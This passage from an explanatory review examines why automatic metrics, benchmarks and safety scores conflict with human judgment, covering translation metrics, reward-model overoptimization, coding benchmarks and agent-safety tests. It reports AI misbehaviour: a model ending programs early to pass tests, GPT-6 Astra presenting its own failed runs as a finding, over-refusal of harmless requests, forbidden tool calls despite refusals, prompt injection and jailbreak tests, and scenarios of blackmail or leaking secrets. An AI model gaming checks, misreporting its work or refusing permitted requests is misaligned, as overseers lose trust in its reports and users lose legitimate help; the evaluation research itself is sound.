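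A one-sided pattern like this can be a sign of interference, and McNemar's test would detect it easily. However, the pattern would also appear if the translations selected using COMET were good paraphrases that chrF scored too low. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared COMET with human ratings from a 2024 translation contest and found a similar distortion. This supports interference as the explanation, although they compared different systems, which may differ in other ways.

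The distortion also spread to related metrics. When translations were chosen by BLEURT score, COMET scores were again too high relative to chrF, though by less than when they were chosen by COMET score. The two metrics' scores have a correlation of 0.75 across translations. The problem would not have been visible in the average COMET score, which fell slightly, from 87.22 to 87.06, when translations were chosen by BLEURT.

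### Predicting what the score should be

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which needs no human ratings. It estimates what score the affected metric would normally give to a translation with the same scores on other metrics. For COMET, the procedure has three steps:

1. Take translations that COMET did not help to choose, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
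2. Train a regression model to predict each COMET score from the other scores. The researchers used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
3. Score the affected system's translations with the other metrics, and use the predicted COMET scores in place of the actual ones.

MINTADJUST was tested on Tower-v2, a system whose entries in the 2024 contest had been chosen using COMET. The test measured how closely each metric matched people in ranking Tower-v2 against other systems, with credit for similar confidence as well as the same order. MINTADJUST scored 0.8278 and unadjusted COMET scored 0.8277. When the comparison included only strong systems, MINTADJUST scored 0.6846 and COMET scored 0.6775.

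These gains are very small. A version that used only reference-based metrics and was trained on all the other systems reached 0.8656, but it was the best of 18 versions tested on the same data. Neither MetricX (0.8219) nor xCOMET (0.8199) improved on COMET, which is further evidence that switching to one related metric is not enough.

The same prediction could also serve as a warning. An evaluator could compute the average residual, which is the actual score minus the predicted one, for several unaffected systems that were not used to train the regression. If these averages all lie between −0.4 and 0.4 and a new system averages 1.5, its COMET score is suspiciously high given its other scores, and people should check a sample of its translations.

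A high residual does not prove interference, because the system may be better in a way that only COMET detects. A random forest also cannot predict a score above the highest in its training data, so an unusually good system can have a high residual for that reason alone. If interference has inflated the other metrics too, the prediction will be too high and the residual too small.

### Two reversals in translation contests

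The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks systems by automatic metrics and then has people rate the translations. In 2024, Tower-v2 came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs that Pombal and colleagues studied, but not in the human ranking.

A similar reversal occurred a year later. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. Professional annotators, who marked the errors in each translation, rated it considerably lower than the best systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won 14 language pairs in the human evaluation. The organisers had combined several families of metrics in the automatic ranking, which should have reduced the effect of any one metric's errors, but not of errors the metrics shared.

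Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system. It was the best entry in the category with restricted training data, where it was among the winners for 10 language pairs. Its metric scores therefore reflected real strength, but they were not an accurate measure of how it compared with the very best systems.

For Tower-v2, interference is a likely cause because the developers used COMET to choose the output. For Shy-hunyuan-MT, the reversal alone is weaker evidence of interference. A large error on one system suggests that the system was fitted to the metrics, because metrics that omitted something people care about should have misjudged many systems. But a system can also have an unusual weakness that the metrics miss. The best test would be to have people rate two versions of the same model, with and without the metric-based step. If that step raised the automatic scores much more than the human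 ratings, optimisation would be the explanation.

### Reward models

The same problem arises when developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a metric, and it interferes indirectly because training on its scores changes the chatbot's weights.

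Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. This model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model for a proxy and tracked both rewards. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

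They expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model's outputs and the original's. This divergence is 0 if the two models give every answer the same probability, and grows as they move apart. The change in gold reward followed two simple curves:

Choosing the best of n answers: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

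Here α is the initial benefit of optimisation and β determines how quickly it declines. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

Choosing the best of n answers gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, choosing from 20 answers raises the gold reward by 0.92. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 147 answers and falls to 0.95 with 1,000. A developer who saw only the proxy reward would have no reason to stop at 147.

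Larger proxy models and more training comparisons raised the peak gold reward. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not improve the gold reward at a given distance from that model, so it worked much like stopping early. The experiment separates the effects of optimisation from those of narrow coverage better than most, because both reward models stayed the same and only the amount of optimisation changed. However, the gold model was imperfect and more consistent than human raters, so the curves may not describe human preferences as well as they describe the gold reward.

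Research since then has found more abrupt failures in models that write code. Their reward often comes from a program, such as a set of tests, and a model can get a high score by exploiting a fault in it, which is called reward hacking. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned during training to end its program before all the tests had run, which the scoring system counted as success. The evaluation group METR reports in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that an AI system it used to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 found many cases of cheating.

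In such cases a reviewer has direct evidence of optimisation, because the transcript shows how the model obtained its score. If the transcript instead shows an ordinary attempt at the task, a gap between the score and the quality of the code is harder to explain.

### Visible and held-out tests

A common safeguard is to show the model some tests and hide others. Results on the two sets can conflict for either reason. Suppose a model must write a function that recognises leap years, and the visible tests are 2000, 2023 and 2024. Program A returns "yes" for every year divisible by 4, while Program B returns "yes" only for 2000 and 2024.

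| Test | Right answer | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible: 2000, 2023, 2024 | Yes, no, yes | Passes all three | Passes all three |
| Held-out: 2028 | Yes | Passes | Fails |
| Held-out: 2100 | No | Fails | Passes |

Program A is wrong about only one year between 1901 and 2100, because the visible tests did not cover the rule that most century years are not leap years. Program B is wrong about 47 of those 200 years because it only stores the test answers. A held-out test of the same kind as the visible ones, such as 2028, can detect a program that fits the tests too closely, while a test of an additional requirement, such as 2100, can detect narrow coverage in the visible tests.

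SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for coding agents, uses tests from real open-source projects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that a model receives the code and a description of the problem, and two sets of tests check its solution. The "fail-to-pass" tests check whether the problem is fixed, and the "pass-to-pass" tests check whether everything else still works.

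But the benchmark is public, so developers may have unintentionally trained on its solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports both leakage into training data and flawed tests. Leakage raises scores without improving skill, and flawed tests can reject correct code or accept wrong code. OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro, but five months later its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

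In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish leakage checks, a list of the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. These would help separate the causes. If a model does much worse on equally difficult tasks written after its training data ended, leakage or over-fitting is likely. If its score changes mainly when the faulty tasks are removed, the tests are the cause.

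### Passing tests and passing review

Code that passes every test may still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined this on 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories. METR judged whether the project could accept one randomly chosen attempt per task without substantial extra work, and compared these judgements with the results of the projects' tests. It found that agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it was, because it lacked adequate tests, broke formatting rules or was of poor quality.

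The tests' narrow coverage is enough to explain most of these problems, because a test of whether a function works doesn't check its documentation or formatting. This would also be true of an agent that had never trained on tests. Training that rewards only passing tests may have made agents neglect everything else, but 18 tasks without a comparison between differently trained agents cannot show that.

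METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a later, larger study of pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions by AI agents. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

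Maintainers are inconsistent and may reject human-written changes that their project had accepted, so METR adjusted its results using a sample of such changes. If maintainers accepted only 70% of the sample, for example, an agent with an acceptance rate of 35% would get an adjusted score of 50%. The estimate of "roughly half" already includes this adjustment.

METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what the agents can do, because they had no chance to respond to feedback. A human developer usually revises a contribution after the first review.

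The Decoder also reports that many of the rejections were for code that did not fix the underlying problem, so differences of taste cannot explain the whole gap. Either narrow tests or over-fitting to the tests could produce such errors. daily.dev's summary of the study adds that the agents may have improved more slowly in the maintainers' judgment than on the benchmark, although the evidence for this is weaker. Over-fitting would widen the gap as developers optimise for the benchmark, but the gap would also widen if agents were improving only at the skills that the tests cover.

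*SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) provides clearer evidence of narrow coverage. Its benchmark has 303 repair tasks from 75 Python projects. Each task has functional tests and separate tests of a requirement taken from a real reviewer's comments. Four language models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, but 221 of these (34%) broke the reviewer's requirement. The functional tests don't check that requirement, which is enough to explain the conflict. Training could still make a model more likely to ignore such requirements, and comparing versions from before and after that training would test this.

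Maintainers' approval is not a perfect reference either. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 contributions by coding agents that projects had accepted, along with 5,044 human contributions to the same projects. The odds that a contribution later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of human contributions needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of task, so the difference may not reflect skill alone. Still, the result shows that some faults get past both the tests and the reviewers.

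Most of this evidence concerns models that newer ones have surpassed. Some recent benchmarks measure acceptance more directly. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* includes FrontierCode, which has 150 tasks built by maintainers and grades code on correctness, tests, scope and the project's conventions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on it. We can't use this score to measure the gap between tests and review for current models, because there is no matching score based on functional tests alone.

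### Equal on benchmarks, unequal at work

A combined benchmark score can also conflict with a direct assessment of work. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index and separately tests whether models can do its employees' tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index. When staff graded the models' work by hand against the standard for employees, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Neither model fully met the standard on any task.

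These percentages are shares of a list of requirements that differ in difficulty. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment by the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The model set the output length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An output like this can satisfy many requirements and still be useless until a person corrects it.

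Hong and colleagues give reasons for both explanations of such gaps. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, which is a form of narrow coverage, and developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks.

The gap between the two models could arise without any optimisation, because an index can give the same total to models with different strengths. For the previous generation, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. If Epoch's work depends more on some skills than the index does, two models can tie on the index and differ widely on Epoch's work.

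The work assessment also draws on few categories of task, with five in the October round. If the later average gave five categories equal weight, a 17-point gap could come from a difference of about 17 points in each or an 85-point difference in just one. The scores for each category would show which is closer to the truth. Having a second set of graders score the outputs, without knowing which model produced them, would show how much the gap depends on the graders.

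Epoch could test whether optimisation contributed by giving both models new, unpublished problems that test the same skills as the benchmarks in its index. If GPT-6.2 Astra fell behind on these, its benchmark scores were probably inflated. If the models remained level but the gap at work persisted, the index probably leaves out skills the work requires, such as judging which results matter.

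## Where do safety scores conflict with judgments of single cases?

A safety score is usually an average, so a few dangerous answers may barely affect it when most answers are harmless. The score may also come from a judge that mistakes dangerous answers for mild ones, or use an unusual definition of "unsafe". Only some of the resulting conflicts with judgments of single cases reveal a model failure.

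### Equal averages, different failures

Suppose a safety test has 50 harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and 50 harmless ones, which it should answer. Model A refuses all the harmful requests, but it also refuses 10 harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Model B answers all the harmless requests, but it also answers 10 harmful ones, and two of those answers contain working instructions for a weapon. Both models handle 90 of the 100 requests correctly.

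The tie depends on the mix of requests. Each model errs on 20% of one kind and never on the other. If *h* is the share of harmful requests, then

Score of A = 1 − 0.2(1 − *h*)

Score of B = 1 − 0.2*h*

| Share of harmful requests | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 84% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 84% | 96% |
| 1% | 80.2% | 99.8% |

Each model behaves the same way in every row, so the preferred model depends on the mix of requests. A developer who tests mostly with harmful requests will prefer model A, and one who samples everyday traffic, where harmful requests are rare, will prefer model B. Reporting the two error rates separately removes this dependence, but it still does not show severity, because providing a weapon recipe and refusing to explain a computer command each count as one error.

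*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 AI safety benchmarks, describes a partial remedy. The benchmark NESSiE pairs a request for information the model must withhold with one for information it may give, and its joint score gives credit only when a model handles both correctly. A model that refuses everything would get 50% on the balanced test above but 0% on such pairs. However, the joint score cannot separate models A and B, because if the 100 requests formed 50 pairs, each model would fail 10 of them. An evaluator needs the separate error rates and the answers themselves to see how the models' faults differ.

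### Averages and critical failures

Some scoring systems grade severity, but averaging the grades can hide the worst cases again. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, present SimpleAudit, a tool for organisations that must choose a model before anyone has built a labelled safety test for their language or sector. One language model, the auditor, poses as a user and probes the model under test over several turns. Another, the judge, reads the conversation and assigns a severity *s* from 0 for a critical failure to 4 for a pass. For N scenarios,

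Score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / (4N)

Critical rate = (number of scenarios with s = 0) / N

A model with a minor fault in every scenario (s = 3) scores 75, the same as a model that passes three quarters of the scenarios and fails the rest critically. Their critical rates are 0% and 25%.

Gautam and colleagues used the tool to compare two model families, Borealis and Google's Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios with ten runs each. At the largest size, Borealis scored 43.7, six points more than Gemma, and had a lower critical rate (15.3% against 22.8%). In the language scenarios, the two families scored about the same, but Borealis had the higher critical rate at three of the four sizes, by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points. If the four scenario categories are similar in size, 3.8 points is only three or four conversations out of about 90, so this is weak evidence that Borealis does worse on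 language. The low absolute results matter more to a buyer, because even the best candidate passed only 21.7% of the time.

### Severe cases that the judge misses

A critical rate is only as accurate as the judge's severity ratings, so Gautam and colleagues compared judges from the Qwen3.5 family against GPT-5 as a reference. They defined the critical-miss rate as the share of cases GPT-5 rated critical or high in severity that the other judge rated low or pass. The rate was 44% for the smallest judge, which has 4 billion parameters, and about 10% for the judges with 35 and 122 billion. When GPT-5 judged the same conversations again, it missed 4% of the severe cases it had found the first time.

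Rank correlation can completely hide a judge's failure to recognize how severe critical failures are. Suppose three models each have 100 conversations, and every conversation is either a critical failure or a pass. A lenient judge rates each critical failure as "low" (3 points instead of 0) and agrees with the reference on every pass.

| Model | Critical failures | Reference score | Lenient judge's score |
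|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 97.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 95 |
| 3 | 30 | 70 | 92.5 |

The lenient judge's critical-miss rate is 100%, so it reports a critical rate of zero for all three models. The correlations between the two judges' scores don't reveal this. Spearman's is 1 because the judges rank the models identically, and Pearson's is 1 because the scores lie on a straight line. Comparing the judges conversation by conversation doesn't reveal it either, because the lenient judge still places every critical failure below every pass.

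The fault in this example is in the instrument, and a common check on such instruments would not detect it. Gautam and colleagues tested whether SimpleAudit could tell ordinary models from "abliterated" versions, which have had their ability to refuse removed. With the two larger judges, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model outscored a run of the altered one 89% to 100% of the time. The lenient judge would also pass this test if the altered models failed more often than the ordinary ones.

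A judge that calls everything critical has a critical-miss rate of zero, so an evaluator also needs to know how often the judge raises false alarms. The rate also treats GPT-5's judgments as correct. If GPT-5 overlooks some kind of harm, a smaller judge that overlooks the same harm appears to be correct. Gautam and colleagues leave calibration against human judgment to future work.

The choice of auditor can also cause a conflict. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the ordinary models all scored nearly the same. Two audits of the same model can therefore give very different scores because one auditor pushed harder.

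A small pilot also found high overall agreement that didn't extend to the severe cases. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) wrote 18 items to test, for example, whether a model treats a command inside a quoted document as an instruction. An LLM judge graded 54 outputs. Its labels matched Reynolds's on 67% to 98% of the outputs, depending on the type of label, but on none of those Reynolds had labelled a safety risk. Most labels were heavily skewed towards one value, which makes high agreement easy. Reynolds's labels are provisional and come from one person, so the result doesn't establish that the judge was wrong each time.

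### Five definitions of an unsafe answer

Two competent judges can also disagree because their instructions define harm differently. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five harm benchmarks and paired each one's prompts with all five scorers. They collected one answer per prompt from each of 13 open models, so all five scorers rated the same text. The table shows the results for the ForbiddenQuestions prompts.

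| Scorer | Basis for an "unsafe" rating | Answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | The model gives some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | The answer is specific and convincing, not a refusal | about 45% |
| HarmEval | The answer raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | At least 4 on a 5-point scale of compliance that breaks policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | The answer contains specific harmful details | about 12% |

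The models and their answers are the same in every row, so these differences come from the scorers. Most of them probably arise because the scorers measure different things. For example, a vague answer about fraud may raise an ethical concern without helping anyone commit fraud. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer has a more serious problem, because it rated nearly everything unsafe on the other prompt sets as well. It gives almost every model the same result, which makes it poorly suited to comparing them, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of their rankings.

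Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points for scorer changes and 9.9 for prompt changes. The pattern held for 8 of the 13 models, and the researchers call it suggestive because their sample is small.

Changing the combination of prompts and scorer affected some models' rankings more than others. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two abliterated models were always among the four least safe, but a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine places. A single benchmark can therefore identify very safe and very unsafe models, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two in the middle.

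Benchmarks ranked the models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. In only four of ten categories, results from different benchmarks on the same harm agreed more closely than results from the same benchmark on different harms. This comparison, which Campbell and Fiske recommended, suggests that a label such as "privacy" covers different behaviour in different benchmarks.

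### One name for several quantities

Solanke found that benchmarks often use the same or nearly the same metric name for different quantities. This makes it harder for readers to allow for such differences.

| Name | Quantities it can refer to |
|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Refusing harmful requests; refusing harmless requests; declining to answer when uncertain |
| Safety score | Never leaking protected information; suiting an answer to the user's personal circumstances; following weighted medical criteria |
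| F1 | Sorting prompts into several classes; detecting harmful content; checking single factual claims |
| Attack success rate | Every successful attack; each successful strategy counted once; successes graded by severity |

A high refusal rate is good in the first sense and bad in the second. The meanings of "attack success rate" can conflict just as sharply. Suppose an attacker tries each of ten strategies ten times against each of two models. Ten attacks succeed against model C, all with the same strategy, and ten succeed against model D, one with each strategy. Both models have a success rate of 10% per attack, but the share of strategies that succeed at least once is 10% for C and 100% for D. The rate per attack is a better measure of how often an attack works, and the rate per strategy is a better measure of how many defences the developer has to repair.

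These conflicts arise because scores with the same name measure different things. Solanke also lists benchmarks that do the reverse, reporting scores from almost the same procedure under different names, which can make them look like independent evidence. Solanke argues from examples and doesn't count how often different metrics share a name. The catalogue proposes that every benchmark publish an exact definition of each metric, including who or what judges the answers and how the benchmark combines the verdicts.

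### Which agent-safety benchmarks agree

The word "safety" also covers very different tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared the rankings of 12 models on four such benchmarks. Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings match, was 0.10. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the benchmarks showed no sign of agreement, although a weak agreement would be easy to miss with only 12 models.

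Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, extended this comparison to as many as 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Three of their benchmarks had enough results to compare:

- **R-Judge.** The model reads records of agents' actions and labels each record safe or unsafe.
- **InjecAgent.** The model acts as an agent and has to ignore malicious instructions planted in the data it reads.
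- **AgentHarm.** The model acts as an agent and receives harmful tasks with several steps. The less of them it completes, the higher its safety score.

They also tested the models on forbidden prompts from StrongREJECT combined with jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's safety training.

| Comparison | Spearman's correlation | Models |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | +0.30 | 21 |
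| R-Judge and AgentHarm | +0.02 | 18 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | −0.33 | 19 |
| AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, adjusted for general knowledge | +0.72 | 19 |

The last two tests agree because both measure compliance with harmful requests. Their correlation is uncertain: when the researchers resampled the developers, the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. The other pairs measure different things, so their disagreement is not evidence against any of the benchmarks. A model may recognise danger in someone else's actions and still carry out a harmful task. Wang and colleagues object only to using one score in place of another when choosing a model.

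A conflict can look meaningful in a small sample. Among the first seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm scores had a correlation of −0.64, as if models that were better at recognising danger were worse at refusing harmful tasks. The pattern disappeared with 18 models. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 would show a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

AgentHarm's score counts both refusals and failed attempts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored highest of the 18 models, but it may have refused the tasks or tried them and failed. Only the transcripts can show which it did.

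On InjecAgent, the same model produced valid output in 116 of 300 cases and resisted the planted instructions in 32% of those. If the invalid outputs count as safe, its score rises to 74%, and if they count as successful attacks, it falls to 12%. Either way, an agent's developer would need to know about the invalid outputs, since they may mean the model cannot do the job.

Claude 3 Haiku came second on AgentHarm but refused 60% of harmless prompts that only sounded dangerous, much like model A in the first example. But across 17 models, the correlation between AgentHarm scores and such over-refusal was only −0.01, so a good score does not generally come from refusing everything.

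### F1 without true negatives

R-Judge's official metric, F1, can give a high score to a model that makes no distinctions at all. Its formula has no term for the safe records that a model correctly passes. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program's F1 is 0.69. In the table, Llama's F1 and the share of unsafe records each of the two models caught are calculated from the other published figures.

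| | Unsafe records caught | Safe records passed | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 100% | 4% | 0.52 | about 0.70 |
| o3-mini | about 55% | 97% | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The two models differ clearly in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the first two columns, but have equal F1 scores. Five of the 21 models with valid results had a lower F1 than the program, although Wang and colleagues found that all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

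F1 is flawed for this purpose. Balanced accuracy is better, but it doesn't show that o3-mini misses almost half of the unsafe records. A monitor needs a high value in the first column if it has to catch dangerous actions, and in the second if it interrupts people's work.

### Safety or general capability?

The choice of metric also affects whether a safety benchmark seems to measure safety. In Wang and colleagues' results, F1 on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The share of safe records passed, calculated from the same model answers, had a correlation of 0.16 with MMLU accuracy.

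Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had raised this problem for safety benchmarks in general in *Safetywashing*. They calculated a capability score for each of several dozen language models from its results on tests such as mathematics and reading comprehension. The score is the first principal component, the weighted combination of results that captures the most variation between models, which was about 71% among chat models. They then correlated the capability score with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer.

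| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising what is morally acceptable) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| BBQ, where the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, where the text leaves the answer open | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy (not echoing the user's opinion) | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A larger model will therefore probably score higher on the first three benchmarks, and its developer can present the gain as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They recommend that creators of new safety benchmarks report how strongly the scores correlate with capability, and that safety researchers focus on problems that making models larger does not solve.

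Measures of calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, can rank models differently depending on the formula. Suppose model E is right 90% of the time but always gives its confidence as 100%, while model F is right 60% of the time and always gives its confidence as 60%. F is perfectly calibrated and E is overconfident, but E gets the better Brier score, 0.10 compared with 0.24. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better.

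The Brier score measures both calibration and accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that its correlation with accuracy on MMLU was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a metric that measures only calibration error. The Brier score is still useful for comparing ways to calibrate a single model, because the model's accuracy stays about the same.

A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability. Better-informed models may repeat fewer misconceptions, in which case TruthfulQA scores should rise with capability. The safetywashing argument concerns what we can infer about safety work from a benchmark gain, and it does not depend on the benchmark measuring the wrong thing.

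*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online summary of the study, describes further limits. The analysis covers benchmarks that developers try to improve on, not tests of whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. The researchers also expect the correlations to change. TruthfulQA scores correlated less with capability among weaker models, and the researchers thought sycophancy might develop in the same way.

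A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* objected that a correlation doesn't measure the size of the improvement. If scores rise from 90.0 to 90.5 in perfect step with capability, the correlation is 1, but the gain is too small to advertise. The objection is sound, and a developer should report both the correlation and how much a benchmark's score typically rises with capability.

Later work supports the warning but weakens any general rule. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy follows reasoning ability, and they report that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial releases. This is close to the misuse that Ren and colleagues described. But Wang and colleagues found that the correlations depend heavily on which models are in the sample. The correlation between MMLU and the share of safe records passed on R-Judge was 0.85 for their first nine models and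 0.16 for 20. Capable models also differed in fictional scenarios that gave them a reason to blackmail someone or leak secrets. Some avoided this in nearly every decision and others in almost none, so a capability score is little help in predicting how a given model will behave there.

### Bias metrics and a reader's judgment

Tests of social bias disagree even when they come from the same family of methods. Asgari, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose two measures of agreement in *Quantifying Metric and Model Agreement in Bias Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The Metric Agreement Score shows how much different metrics agree in their rankings of bias, and the Model Agreement Score does the same for different models. The researchers applied both scores to eight language models, seven bias metrics and nine collections of text.

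Metrics that score generated text were often independent of one another, and so were metrics based on probabilities. HONEST, which looks for hurtful sentence completions, was independent of the toxicity metrics. They most likely measure different things, since a sentence can express a demeaning stereotype in polite words. Models from DeepSeek reversed the rankings that most other models produced. Asgari and colleagues conclude that a method that reduces bias in one model family may not work in another.

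Replacing one kind of test with another does not resolve such conflicts. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* compares the usual probability tests for bias with a new test that checks which conclusions a model draws from a sentence. Across seven model families, the two kinds of test had a very low correlation. Different versions of the new test also had a very low correlation with each other, and the new test was less stable than the probability tests. That instability is a reason to doubt the new test before concluding that the models are at fault.

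Subramonian and colleagues found that fixed-sentence and free-text tests for misgendering conflicted 20.2% of the time overall and 24.2% of the time for the pronoun "xe". The correlation between the tests was close to zero on one dataset and moderate on another, so their level of agreement on one dataset doesn't carry over to others.

The direction of a conflict affects whether it reveals a real failure. A model that ranks the right pronoun highest in a fixed sentence but uses a wrong one when it writes freely has a real failure, which shows up only in the free text. If the model ranks a wrong pronoun highest but then writes freely without pronouns, repeating the person's name instead, a reader may find nothing to object to.

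Subramonian and colleagues also had people annotate 2,400 generated texts. The annotators found that misgendering goes well beyond pronouns, into forms that the automatic tests do not cover. For example, a text can call someone who uses "they" an "actress" without using a wrong pronoun. A model that writes such a text could pass both automatic tests, and only a person reading the text would notice the failure.

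## When do a model's words, test behaviour and real conduct conflict?

A model's words and actions conflict when they depend on different features of a situation. A model may refuse a request in chat but carry out a similar one when it has the tools, or rate itself as cautious and then act rashly. Its behaviour in a test can also differ from its behaviour in real use, because the test lacked the conditions that cause a failure or because the model detected that it was being tested.

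### Four kinds of evidence

A model is aligned if it behaves as its developers and users intend. Developers have four kinds of evidence about this.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Statements, such as refusals, self-ratings and written-out reasoning | What the model says under a given prompt, and sometimes why it acted | Whether its actions will match, or whether the stated reasons are complete |
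| Behaviour in a test | What the model does under chosen, repeatable conditions | What it does under conditions the test lacks |
| Conduct in use | Failures with real consequences | How common failures are, since many go unnoticed |
| Internal states | Information that the model does not express | Whether that information affects behaviour, unless researchers alter it and see what changes |

People often assume that one kind of evidence predicts another. For example, they take refusals in chat as a sign that an agent will not do harm. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested such assumptions.

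### Refusals in text and tool calls

Agents act through tool calls, which are commands that another program runs, such as a database query or a bank transfer. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models simulated tools in regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and asked them for data they were not allowed to access. They scored text and actions separately. They counted a conversation as a gap if the model's final message refused the request and revealed no personal data, but the model had attempted a forbidden call.

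All six models produced gaps. Even when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told the models to check that each action was authorised, they still produced 219 gaps, in about 5% of conversations. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call ranged from 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 conversations where it refused.

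Some of these gaps may not be contradictions, because a model could query a database, see patient records in the result and then decline to continue. Cartagena and Teixeira think this explanation is hard to defend when the model made only one forbidden call, as it did in 76% of the 219 cases. But a model that changed course after seeing the records would also make one call and then refuse. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) gives stronger evidence of contradiction because it compares text and calls within a single turn. In that study, 34% of the open-weight models' harmful calls came with a genuine refusal in the same turn.

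Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, instead compared separate conversations. They gave five open-weight models each of 384 harmful requests twice, once in plain chat and once with tools, and measured how often a model that refused in chat made an unsafe tool call. The last column below is calculated from their other figures.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if it had refused in chat | Unsafe call, if it had not |
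|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

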